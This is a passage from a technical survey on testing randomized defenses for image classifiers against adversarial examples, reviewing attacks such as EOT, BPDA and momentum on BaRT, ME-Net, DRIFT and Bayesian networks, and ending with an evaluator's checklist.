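The main obstacle is computation, because the number of gradients to compute is the number of steps times the draws per step times the number of restarts. For SAP, Dhillon and colleagues estimated that computing one gradient for 512 images, averaged over 1,000 draws, would take about six hours on eight GPUs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner nonetheless argued that evaluators should not artificially limit an attacker's computing power. If an attack succeeds equally often on two defenses but takes ten seconds on the first and one second on the second, the first is no more robust.

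An attack can fail even when the curve is flat. If the gradient within each draw is useless, for example because a step of the defense has no proper derivative, averaging over more draws won't help. The evaluator should therefore also vary the number of attack steps and their size, and compare the result with attacks that don't use the defense's gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a better loss and optimizer can also cut the defense's accuracy far below its accuracy under plain EOT.

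### A randomized model from September 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reported high robustness for a randomized CIFAR-10 model trained without adversarial examples. The model uses a type of network introduced in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato and colleagues, 2025). Its basic units are small rotating vectors that pull their neighbors toward a common direction, and they start in random directions each time the model runs. Habibi and colleagues first trained the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, then to classify images.

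They attacked the model in several ways at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack, which needs no gradients | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps, 5 EOT samples | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 EOT samples | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for random models, 20 EOT samples | 76.63% |
| Transfer of 100-step PGD from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The AutoAttack figure is an average over five trained models, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. This version of AutoAttack runs only the two APGD attacks.

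Habibi and colleagues pointed out that Square Attack did less damage than the gradient attacks, as it should if the gradients are informative. But random outputs also hamper Square Attack, which compares losses to decide whether to keep each change. More worrying, adversarial examples made on an unrelated standard network did more damage than any attack on the model itself, as had happened with SAP. Habibi and colleagues acknowledged that stronger adaptive attacks might lower accuracy further. The evidence supports a robust accuracy of at most 70.59%, below the 73.71% and 75.28% that the paper lists for two leading adversarially trained models.

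They did not vary the number of EOT samples on its own. The runs with 5 and 20 samples also differed in attack method and restarts, so comparing them doesn't show whether 20 is enough. But a similar model with the randomness switched off scored 76.81%, about the same as the random one, so too few samples probably isn't the main problem. If something is masking the gradients, it is more likely the rotating units themselves.

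Other results from the same paper are hard to interpret. When the vectors had four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% but accuracy under attack fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues took this as a sign that robustness depends on tightly constrained units. The result shows that the attack can defeat a closely related random model, but the two-dimensional version may have scored higher under attack only because its gradients are worse. Two of the listed training runs had identical settings but scored 75.85% and 30.13% under attack, with no explanation for the gap.

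As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent re-test, although the code is public. An evaluator could start with the version without randomness, since the full four-attack AutoAttack can handle it. Perturbations computed on the four-dimensional version might also transfer better than those from a ResNet-50, because that version is so similar to the model under attack. For the random version, the evaluator could start PGD from the transferred images and keep the best result for each, which would give PGD better starting points than its own gradients have produced.

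## Testing defenses that transform the input at random

Random resizing and padding alters an image in one simple way, and EOT broke it in 2018. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) proposes BaRT, a defense that combines many alterations. BaRT draws on 25 image operations, such as blurring, adding noise, shifting colors and cropping. For each image, it selects up to ten, gives them random settings and applies them one after another in random order. A network trained on images altered this way then classifies the result. The defender can also alter several copies of the image and combine the network's predictions.

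NVIDIA's account of the project, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, gives the main results on ImageNet. The team could defeat each transform on its own. With ten combined, accuracy under attack was 36%, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a 24-fold improvement. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76% to 65%. NVIDIA also counted the computation required of an attacker as protection, since running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on its DGX servers.

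### Learned gradients and exact gradients

Some of BaRT's operations have no useful derivative, so Raff and colleagues attacked it with a learned form of BPDA. They trained a small network to approximate each operation's output and used that network's gradient in place of the operation's own.

Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT with advice from its designers, who could not release their code or weights. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. Every attack took 40 PGD steps with EOT, and only the source of the gradients differed:

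| Gradients used in the attack | Full BaRT | Only differentiable operations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Learned imitations for most operations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Every operation treated as if it did nothing | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradients wherever available | 25.24% | 26.06% |

Using the learned gradients worked less well than ignoring the operations altogether. The operations without exact gradients also seem to add no protection, since accuracy in the last row is about the same with and without them.

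A chain of ten operations makes errors costly. If J_s is the matrix of derivatives of operation s, the gradient that reaches the image is

J_1ᵀ J_2ᵀ ⋯ J_10ᵀ ∇L,

so one badly wrong factor can spoil the whole product. Some factors were bound to be wrong. The imitating networks had six small convolutional layers, so each output pixel depended only on input pixels within 11 positions of it. Cropping a 224-pixel image and enlarging the result moves pixels much further than that. The networks had also trained on untouched photographs, but during the attack they received images that earlier operations had already altered.

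An imitation can closely match a function's outputs and still have very different gradients. For example, f(x) and f(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes differ by up to 10. NVIDIA had reasoned that if two functions are nearly equal, their gradients should be too. BaRT's imitations may not even have been that close. Sitawarin and colleagues trained theirs to a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, which on a 0-to-1 scale allows a typical error of up to 0.1, or about 25/255, more than the attacker's whole budget.

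They advised designers to use only operations with exact gradients. In their own defense, they replaced the rounding inside JPEG compression with round(x) + (x − round(x))³, which stays close to rounding but has a usable gradient. Because the defense runs this version, an attacker can compute its gradient directly instead of approximating it.

### A tuned defense and a stronger attack

BaRT might have failed only because its designers chose poor settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues looked for the strongest defense of this kind they could build. They started with 33 operations and used an automated search to adjust how strongly or how often each one acts, training and attacking a new network for each candidate setting. The final Imagenette defense draws 14 operations from a set of 18 for each copy of the image and averages the output probabilities over 20 copies.

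Plain expectation over transformation (EOT) lowered the defense's accuracy from 89.0% to 70.8%, but an improved attack lowered it to 6.3%. An evaluator using the usual convergence checks, which increase the number of samples or steps until accuracy levels off, would have stopped near 70% and missed this gap. In 200-step runs of plain EOT, accuracy was 74.8% with 5 samples per step, 74.5% with 10 and 76.1% with 20. With 10 samples per step, going from 200 steps to 800 lowered accuracy only from 73.4% to 71.7%.

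The improved attack starts with a different loss. It averages the logits, which are the network's raw scores before softmax turns them into probabilities, and maximizes the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one:

L = max_{j≠y} F_j − F_y, where F = E_r[ f(t_r(x + δ)) ].

Here t_r is the sequence of operations on draw r. The linear loss does not match the defense's decision rule, which averages probabilities, but it gave a stronger attack than cross-entropy on the averaged probabilities, which does match. After 800 steps, accuracy was 58.3% with the linear loss and 65.1% with cross-entropy.

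The likely reason is that the losses weight individual draws differently. With two classes, a draw that gives the correct class probability p contributes to the gradient of the averaged probability in proportion to p(1 − p). A draw with p = 0.5 then counts about 13 times as much as one with p = 0.98, so a few borderline draws dominate the average and make the estimate noisy. Under the linear loss, every draw counts equally as long as the best wrong class stays the same. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the lowest gradient variance for the linear loss and the highest for plain EOT.

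A perturbation computed on ten draws of the random transformation has to transfer to other draws. Of four techniques borrowed from research on transfer attacks, only the skip gradient method helped in every setting. It applies to residual networks, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. The method replaces the block's derivative, 1 + g′(x), with 1 + 0.5·g′(x), which gives more weight to the gradient that bypasses the correction. That part of the gradient tends to carry simple image features, which transfer better. An attack combining this method with the linear loss reduced the defended model's accuracy to 51.7% after 800 steps.

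The largest gain came from momentum. Instead of stepping along the newest gradient estimate G, the attack keeps a running sum

v ← μv + sign(G)

and steps along v. With μ = 0.9 the sum mostly reflects the last ten steps or so, and with μ = 0.99 the last hundred. Momentum therefore averages out noise across steps, much as EOT does within a step. The best μ varied from one defense to another, so the attack uses aggregated momentum (AggMo), which keeps six running sums with different values of μ and steps along their average.

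Plain EOT gives every draw its own random sequence of operations. A further change, described only in the paper's appendix, makes all the draws within a step share one random sequence and differ only in their settings. The resulting gradient estimate is biased but less noisy. This change alone lowered the defense's accuracy under plain EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%. Every attack except the plain EOT baseline used it, so the baseline's loss only partly explains why that attack is weaker.

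| Attack on the tuned Imagenette defense | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain EOT | 70.79% |
| Plain EOT with a shared sequence | 51.44% |
| Linear loss and skip gradients, no momentum | 51% |
| Aggregated momentum without the new loss | 23% |
| Linear loss, skip gradients and aggregated momentum | 6.34% |

The full attack needs more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levels off. The automated search tested each candidate with only 100 attack steps, so it may have favored settings that slow attacks down over ones that remove adversarial examples.

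### Why AutoAttack left 85%

AutoAttack with ten EOT samples lowered the same defense's accuracy only from 89.0% on clean images to 85.5%. One reason is that AutoAttack stops at the first wrong answer, which may result from a single random draw of the transformation.

Early stopping explains only part of the failure. When Sitawarin and colleagues counted an image as broken if the defense misclassified it even once during the attack, accuracy was still 77.3%, higher than under plain EOT, so AutoAttack's searches must also have been weak. Its version for random models, with 20 samples, did even worse, leaving accuracy at 88.6%. Habibi and colleagues used that version on their network of rotating units, so their 76.63% may also overstate the network's robustness.

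### CIFAR-10 and adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the choice of attack mattered much less. The defense that Sitawarin and colleagues tuned had 81.1% accuracy on clean images, 33.8% under plain EOT and 29.9% under the improved attack. An ordinary network had 0% under attack, so the transformations may provide some real robustness. But two adversarially trained networks without randomness had 45.3% and 46.9% under attack, with about the same clean accuracy.

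Combining random transformations with adversarial training raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 41.3%, still below adversarial training alone. On Imagenette, the figure was only 8.7% for the combination, compared with 37.1% for adversarial training alone. The combined defense was trained against a 50-step attack, five times the usual length but far short of the 1,000 steps the attack needs. The noise makes strong adversarial examples harder to generate, including those a defender needs for training.

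The evaluation in the ME-Net paper had the same problem. ME-Net deletes pixels at random, rebuilds the image by estimating the missing values from the rest, and trains its network on the rebuilt images. The paper's attack was PGD, with BPDA used to treat the deletion and rebuilding as an identity function when computing gradients. It used several restarts but did not average gradients over the random deletions.

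Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and measured 35% accuracy for ME-Net and 50% for a version with adversarial training. Averaging over 40 random deletions at each step lowered these figures to 15% and 32%. The same kind of network with adversarial training but without ME-Net kept over 40% accuracy, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. They suspected that the attack used in training had been too weak.

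They also attacked the network from the version without adversarial training, this time without the deletion and rebuilding steps, and could not get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the 15% may therefore come from what the network learned in training rather than from randomness when it runs.

### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

Attacks on ME-Net needed to average over its randomness, but attacks on some other defenses succeeded without averaging. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated five published EOT attacks without the averaging. The attack on random resizing and padding still succeeded on every image, with 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000. The attack on stochastic activation pruning also succeeded on every image, with 500 instead of 5,000. The other three attacks used smaller steps and succeeded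 on 96% to 99% of images.

Gao and colleagues concluded that most defenses of this kind are not random enough to stop ordinary PGD. EOT began to help only when the defense used more randomness, such as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the pixel range. Against that noise, a targeted attack with 1,000 gradient computations per image succeeded 40.3% of the time with ten samples per step and 34.8% with one.

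A designer could respond by adding more randomness, as BaRT does. The network then has to train on transformed images to stay accurate, and this training teaches it to ignore the transformations. A classifier F is invariant to the transformations t_r if

F(t_r(x)) = F(x) for every draw r and every input x.

Such a classifier gives the same answers with the defense as without it, even on adversarial examples, so the defense protects nothing.

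Gao and colleagues worked out the intermediate cases in a small example. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier goes by its sign. The defense adds random noise with mean 1 and variance σ². Retraining then moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to undo the shift, and a majority vote over many draws cancels the remaining noise. With σ = 1 and an attack budget of 0.5, their formulas give:

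| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise and retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retraining and voting | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The robustness reported for the defense is the measure in the last column, which rises when noise is added and falls again as the classifier recovers its clean accuracy. The defended classifier's ordinary robust accuracy never exceeds that of the undefended classifier. The defense looks better in the last column only because the noise already causes some of the errors that an attacker would otherwise cause.

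Their theorem covers only this kind of setting, with a linear classifier, normally distributed data and added noise. For real networks, the evidence comes from experiments. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT with up to six operations on Imagenette, because training with all 25 would have taken too much computation. Fine-tuning on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

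Sitawarin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one group of operations at a time. Noise alone kept 8.4% accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy to 80.9%. Blurring, color changes, edge detection and stylization each left clean accuracy above 94% and accuracy under attack at 0%.

The trade-off need not hold for every design. The argument from perfect invariance requires the network to ignore the transformations on every input, but training enforces this only on clean images. A network might ignore them on clean images and still react to them on adversarial ones, which Gao and colleagues suggested as a goal for future defenses. Training on altered images may also produce some robustness that remains without the alterations, as it seems to have done for ME-Net's network. Random transformations can hinder a black-box attacker who can make only a few queries, although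 Gao and colleagues found no evidence that they work against white-box attacks.

### DRIFT's claims

DRIFT, a defense by Guesmi and Shafique, appeared in September 2025 and at ICLR 2026. It puts four filters in front of a frozen classifier and picks one at random for each query. Training pushes the filters' gradients to conflict, and also rewards correct answers through every filter so that predictions on clean images still agree.

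The DRIFT paper reports that, on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, a vision transformer with DRIFT had 80.5% clean accuracy and 56.7% accuracy under PGD with EOT. The paper's text highlights a higher figure, 64.2%, from an attack that also uses BPDA. The lower figure is the relevant one, because DRIFT's filters are differentiable and BPDA only replaces a correct gradient with a worse one.

That attack took 40 steps and averaged only five samples at each. In a separate test on the same type of network, Guesmi and Shafique measured 57.6% accuracy with 5 samples, 44.4% with 10 and 38.6% with 20. Going from 10 to 20 samples still lowered accuracy by almost six points, so it had not leveled off. The evidence supports a robust accuracy of at most 38.6%.

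With only four filters, an attacker can average all four gradients at each step instead of sampling, which takes less computation than sampling five. This attack can work even when the gradients disagree. If the four gradients have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, their average has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so a small step along it raises the loss through every filter at half the fastest possible rate.

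Guesmi and Shafique's theorem covers only perturbations computed on a single filter, and so do their transfer tests. When they attacked one filter and tested the transformer with another, accuracy was between 71% and 77%. They did not report accuracy with the attacked filter, which would have shown how robust each fixed version is on its own.

Guesmi and Shafique also checked for gradient masking and found that the gradients closely matched measured changes in the loss and that the loss surface looked smooth. But the surface plot averaged 128 draws and reused the same draws at every point, which removes the noise present in a five-sample attack. The tuned Imagenette defense had exact gradients too, and testing it with plain EOT still overestimated its accuracy by more than 60 points. Guesmi and Shafique tried attacks with momentum and skip gradients, but only with an attacker who did not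 know about the filters.

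## Testing Bayesian and other random-weight networks

In a Bayesian neural network, the randomness is in the weights instead of the image. Ordinary training settles on one set of weights w. Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over weights, which favors those that explain the training data D well:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w).

Here p(w) is the prior, the distribution assumed before training, and p(w | D) is the posterior. To classify an image, the system draws several sets of weights from the posterior, runs the network with each, and averages the output probabilities.

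Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for neural networks, so practitioners approximate it in one of three main ways:

- **Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** wanders through the space of weights and collects samples roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) call it the "gold standard", but say it is practical only up to a few hundred thousand parameters.
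- **Variational inference** fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, usually a separate normal distribution for each weight. It scales to large networks but ignores correlations between weights.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** switches off random neurons during prediction as well as training, much as stochastic activation pruning does.

### The vanishing-gradient argument

The main theoretical case for robustness comes from Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. Real images make up a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Carbone and colleagues treat that part as a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and argue as follows:

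1. With unlimited data, a fully trained and extremely wide network has zero loss everywhere on the surface. Moving along the surface doesn't change the loss, so any remaining gradient points straight off it.
2. The data say nothing about how the network should behave off the surface. For any network with off-surface gradient v, there is another that gives the same answers on the surface but has gradient −v.
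3. Both networks fit the data equally well, so under a prior that favors neither they are equally probable, and their gradients cancel.

At almost every point x on the surface, the expected gradient is therefore zero:

E_w[ ∇_x L(x, w) ] = 0.

A two-pixel example shows why this could be real robustness rather than gradient masking. Suppose the second pixel is always 0 in the data, and each network computes a score g(x₁) + a·x₂, whose sign decides the class. Training doesn't constrain a, so a symmetric prior leaves it equally likely to be positive or negative. An attacker can fool any one network by changing x₂, but a change that lowers the score in half the networks raises it in the other half. The averaged prediction therefore stays in the same class however much x₂ changes.

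The theorem assumes infinite width, unlimited data and averaging over the exact posterior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that no real network meets these conditions and that they had no rigorous way to tell how close one comes. For the gradients to cancel, networks with gradient v must be exactly as probable overall as networks with gradient −v, so it is not enough for an opposite network to exist.

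Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, described the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and proved a version of it. They used the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, whose average prediction depends on how similar the input x is to each training image x_i. For standard fully connected networks, that similarity depends on the dot products x·x_i, x·x and x_i·x_i. If all the data lie in a flat subspace, and v is a unit vector at right angles to it, then moving x a distance t along v gives

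(x + tv)·x_i = x·x_i and (x + tv)·(x + tv) = x·x + t².

The first product doesn't change, and the second has zero slope at t = 0, so the off-surface gradient of the average prediction is zero for any amount of training data. But t² grows as the attacker moves further away, and the prediction may change with it. The theorem therefore rules out an off-surface slope at the original image, but not an adversarial example elsewhere within the budget. PGD usually starts from a random point off the surface, where the slope may not be zero.

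Real images don't lie in a flat subspace either, although Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately where the surface is nearly flat. With limited data, the loss may still rise along the surface, which gives an attacker a direction to follow.

The cancellation shows up in small experiments. Bortolussi and colleagues trained networks on points along a line in two dimensions. With 512 hidden neurons, the average gradient pointing off the line was 0.01 to 0.05 for HMC networks and 0.12 for an ordinary network. With 16 neurons, the corresponding values were 0.06 to 0.11 and 0.43.

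### When random noise beats the gradient

Carbone and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing. With a budget of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, they compared two gradient attacks with one that raises or lowers each pixel at random:

| Data and approximation | Random changes | One gradient step | PGD, 15 steps |
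|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

They took the success of random changes as evidence that vanishing gradients made the other attacks ineffective. That success is also a standard symptom of gradient masking. Another is that one step did more damage than 15 steps in three of the four rows. The MNIST result for HMC supports a robust accuracy of at most 85.0%, not 97.0%.

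The follow-up paper reported lower figures for a smaller network. On MNIST at the same budget, accuracy under PGD was 86.4% with HMC, 50.8% with variational inference and 33.4% with ordinary training. Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients, and found the Bayesian networks more robust to it. But ZOO estimates the gradient from small differences in the output, so it can fail for the same reason as PGD if the gradient is close to zero.

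### Errors in the attack code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind several robustness claims and found errors that weakened the attacks. One error, applying softmax twice, affected every earlier evaluation they examined. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax, but standard attack software is designed for raw scores and applies softmax again. With ten classes, a correct label with probability 1 is then treated as having probability 23%, and one with probability 0 as having 8.5%. The loss therefore ranges only from 1.46, when the network is certain of the correct label, to 2.46, when it is certain of a wrong one.

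Carbone and colleagues' code also averaged the gradients of each network's loss, although the defense averages the networks' predictions. The networks' raw scores were so large that numerical problems made the gradient zero for many images. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network.

With these repairs, 40-step PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST to 2.2% for HMC and 0.1% for variational inference, compared with the reported 97.0% and 93.8%. However, the new test used a budget of 0.3, three times the original, so the errors don't account for the whole drop. The code for a 2021 method of training Bayesian networks with certificates had the same softmax and averaging errors, and it allows a fairer comparison. On FashionMNIST at a budget of 0.1, an HMC network kept 40% accuracy under the faulty attack and, according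 to Feng and colleagues, about 6% under the corrected one.

They also re-tested a 2021 defense by Jiaru Zhang and others, which adds a penalty during training to make a Bayesian network more robust. The original evaluation computed gradients from one randomly drawn network and used a PGD step size of 10,000, so every step went to the edge of the perturbation budget. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 3.6% with the original code and 0.04% with the corrected version.

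### Comparing Bayesian and ordinary networks

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four approximations. The fourth, function-space variational inference, fits a distribution over the functions a network computes instead of over its weights directly. Each of the 40 PGD steps used the loss of the prediction averaged over ten weight draws, and the final test averaged over 100. For a four-layer network, the results were:

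| Training | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | FashionMNIST, no attack | FashionMNIST, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Variational | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Function-space variational | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

With a larger network on CIFAR-10, the three approximations other than HMC kept between 4% and 5% accuracy under attack at 8/255. A one-step attack left the function-space version with 44% accuracy, which would have overstated its robustness.

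A test can't reveal a modest advantage for Bayesian training if its budget is large enough to break every network. Feng and colleagues therefore tested smaller budgets too, and still found no significant difference from ordinary networks. This casts doubt on the large gap that Bortolussi and colleagues reported, but doesn't rule it out for their networks, which had a different design. HMC has also been tested only on small networks. Feng and colleagues' HMC network had about 100,000 parameters.

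*Is It Certainly a Deepfake? (2025)* tested a Bayesian network that detects AI-generated faces and similarly found that adversarial examples reduced its accuracy by an average of 93.53%.

### Using uncertainty to detect attacks

A Bayesian network might still be useful if it is unsure about adversarial images and can refuse to classify them. Its total uncertainty is the entropy H of its averaged prediction, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. It has two parts:

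H(E_w[p]) = E_w[H(p)] + I(y; w).

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The second, called epistemic uncertainty, measures how much they disagree. Adversarial images lie away from the training data, so one might expect the networks to disagree about them.

Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that epistemic uncertainty helped detect attacks on a network that distinguished cats from dogs. Feng and colleagues found that the evaluation had left normalization layers in training mode, so predictions for one image depended on the others in its batch. The code had also clipped noisy comparison images from a 0-to-255 scale to values between 0 and 1, which destroyed most of their content and made the network's uncertainty on them unusually low. With the errors fixed, detection was no better than chance.

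To test their own networks, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one scores 50%, and one that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%. They designed a two-stage attack called PGD+, which uses 40 steps to cause an error and another 40 to lower the uncertainty, while staying within the original budget.

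| Approximation | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | 41.3% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Variational | 35.3% | 20.3% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| Function-space variational | 38.8% | 17.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

Most scores were far below 50% even under plain PGD, which isn't designed to reduce uncertainty. This is probably because PGD keeps raising the loss after the first error, which pushes the image far into the wrong class, where the networks' predictions agree again. The exception was HMC on MNIST, where the detector still did somewhat better than chance.

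Epistemic uncertainty does not seem especially useful for detecting adversarial examples. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty (2024)* found that it worked less well than total uncertainty or the average uncertainty of individual networks.

Attackers can also make unfamiliar images look familiar. Feng and colleagues gave digit classifiers pictures of clothing, altered to lower the networks' uncertainty. On the same scoring scale, HMC scored 47% and the other approximations between 15% and 20%, so most of the networks rejected real digits before clothing. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models (2025)* reports that lowering uncertainty on unfamiliar images was harder than raising it on digits, although a large enough perturbation nearly erased the difference between the two groups. Adversarial training may help, since *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training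 Against Uncertainty Attacks (2024)* reports that it also makes uncertainty estimates harder to manipulate.

### Random weights with adversarial training

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) found that Bayesian training alone added no robustness, so they combined it with adversarial training in *Adv-BNN*. Each weight has its own mean and spread, which training adjusts so that the network classifies adversarial examples correctly. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.035, they reported 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 31.1% for adversarial training without random weights.

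They drew one new set of weights at each step of the attack, assuming the noise would cancel out over many steps. Accuracy changed little between 20 and 1,000 steps, so they concluded that a stronger attacker would gain almost nothing.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over several weight draws at each step instead. He tested the defense on STL-10, another ten-class image collection, using the designers' code and trained models:

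| Network | No attack | Budget 0.035, one draw | Budget 0.035, averaged | Budget 0.07, one draw | Budget 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

An ordinary adversarially trained network, which has no random draws to average, scored 53.9% on clean images, 30.6% at the smaller budget and 10.8% at the larger one.

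At the smaller budget, the Adv-BNN paper reported a lead of 10.2 points over ordinary adversarial training. Averaging the attack's gradients over several draws of the weights reduced that lead by 7.3 points, and comparing against Zimmermann's better-tuned baseline reduced it by another 3.2. The one-draw attack was weaker even though Zimmermann ran it until more steps made no difference, so a flat curve across steps doesn't show that an attack has averaged enough draws.

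Adv-BNN may still have a small advantage, since it matched the ordinary network's robustness at the smaller budget and was six points more accurate on clean images. The version trained on averaged attacks was slightly more robust than the ordinary network at both budgets, but Zimmermann thought the training settings might explain the difference. His attack also averaged the gradients of separate losses, while the defense averages predictions, so an attack that also averaged predictions might lower Adv-BNN's measured robustness further.

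Another approach adds noise to a single set of weights without approximating a posterior. *Parametric Noise Injection (2018)* replaces each weight v with v + α·η, where η is random noise and α is a noise level, usually shared across a layer, that the network learns during adversarial training. The method exempts α from weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, because the penalty tends to shrink the noise to nothing. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks (2020)* adds noise to a network's internal features and learns how strong the noise should be in different directions.

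These defenses need the same tests as Adv-BNN. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security (2022)* examines Parametric Noise Injection and, as its title indicates, warns that a defense can show none of the usual symptoms of gradient masking and still not be robust.

### How sampling at prediction time affects an attack

An attacker computes a perturbation on one set of weight draws, and the defense classifies the result using another. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out when the perturbation carries over. Let m be the correct class's lead over a wrong class, and let g be the gradient of that lead for the draws used at prediction time. For a linear classifier, the perturbation δ fails to make the wrong class win exactly when

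m / (‖g‖ · cos α) > ‖δ‖,

where α is the angle between δ and the direction that reduces the lead fastest. If α is 90 degrees or more, the perturbation fails at any length.

Averaging over more draws during the attack makes this angle smaller. Suppose the mean gradient has length 1, and each network's gradient differs from it by a random vector of length 5. In high dimensions, the average of n gradients has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + 25/n) with the mean. Compared with an attack using the exact mean, an attack therefore needs a perturbation about 5.1 times as long with one draw, 1.9 times as long with 10 draws, and 1.1 times as long with 100.

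Averaging more draws at prediction time brings g closer to the mean gradient, which reduces the angle, but it also makes g shorter because the random parts cancel. These two effects offset each other, so the attack's average effect on the lead stays the same. Däubener and Fischer checked this on six networks, mostly with one-step attacks. When the number of prediction draws rose from 1 to 100, accuracy under attack changed by less than one point for five of the networks and rose by 3.3 points for the sixth.

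They concluded that randomness at prediction time leaves some protection however many draws the attacker averages. But their condition describes whether a given perturbation fails, not whether a better one exists. In the linear case, a perturbation that follows the exact mean gradient reduces the lead, on average, as much as any perturbation of the same length can. Noisy gradients only mean that the attacker needs more draws to find that direction, while a short mean gradient reduces the damage the perturbation can do.

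### Steps for an evaluator

Much of this procedure follows Feng and colleagues' recommendations:

1. **Check the code.** Freeze the normalization layers, leave dropout and other random parts switched on, and make sure that softmax runs only once.

2. **Attack fixed versions.** Set each weight to its mean, or switch dropout off, and run standard attacks. Repeat this for several fixed weight draws and transfer the results to the full defense. An HMC network that always averages the same stored samples is already deterministic, so the attacker can compute its exact gradient.

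3. **Attack the averaged prediction.** Average the probabilities before computing the loss. Then try the linear loss on averaged raw scores, which worked better than the matching loss against random image transformations.

4. **Increase the number of weight draws.** Feng and colleagues needed only ten per step, but their networks had no adversarial training, so a defense like Adv-BNN may need more.

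5. **Look for useless gradients.** Count the images whose gradient is zero, compare PGD with random pixel changes, and increase the budget until the network fails. If it doesn't fail, or if random changes do more damage, rescale the raw scores or use a different attack.

6. **Train a deterministic counterpart.** Use the same architecture, data and adversarial training, and tune it just as carefully. Compare the two networks at several budgets, including small ones at which both still classify many images correctly.

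7. **Attack the rejection rule, if there is one.** Use PGD+ to cause a confident error, and separately try to make the network reject ordinary images.

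## Attacking several weak defenses combined

Suppose a system runs three detectors, each of which misses 10% of adversarial examples, and rejects an image if any of them flags it. Multiplying the three rates suggests that only 0.1% of attacks should get through. But that is valid only if the detectors fail independently. In general,

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) · P(2 misses | 1 missed) · P(3 misses | 1 and 2 missed),

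and the last two factors may be far above 10%. If all three detectors miss the same images, the combined system still misses 10%.

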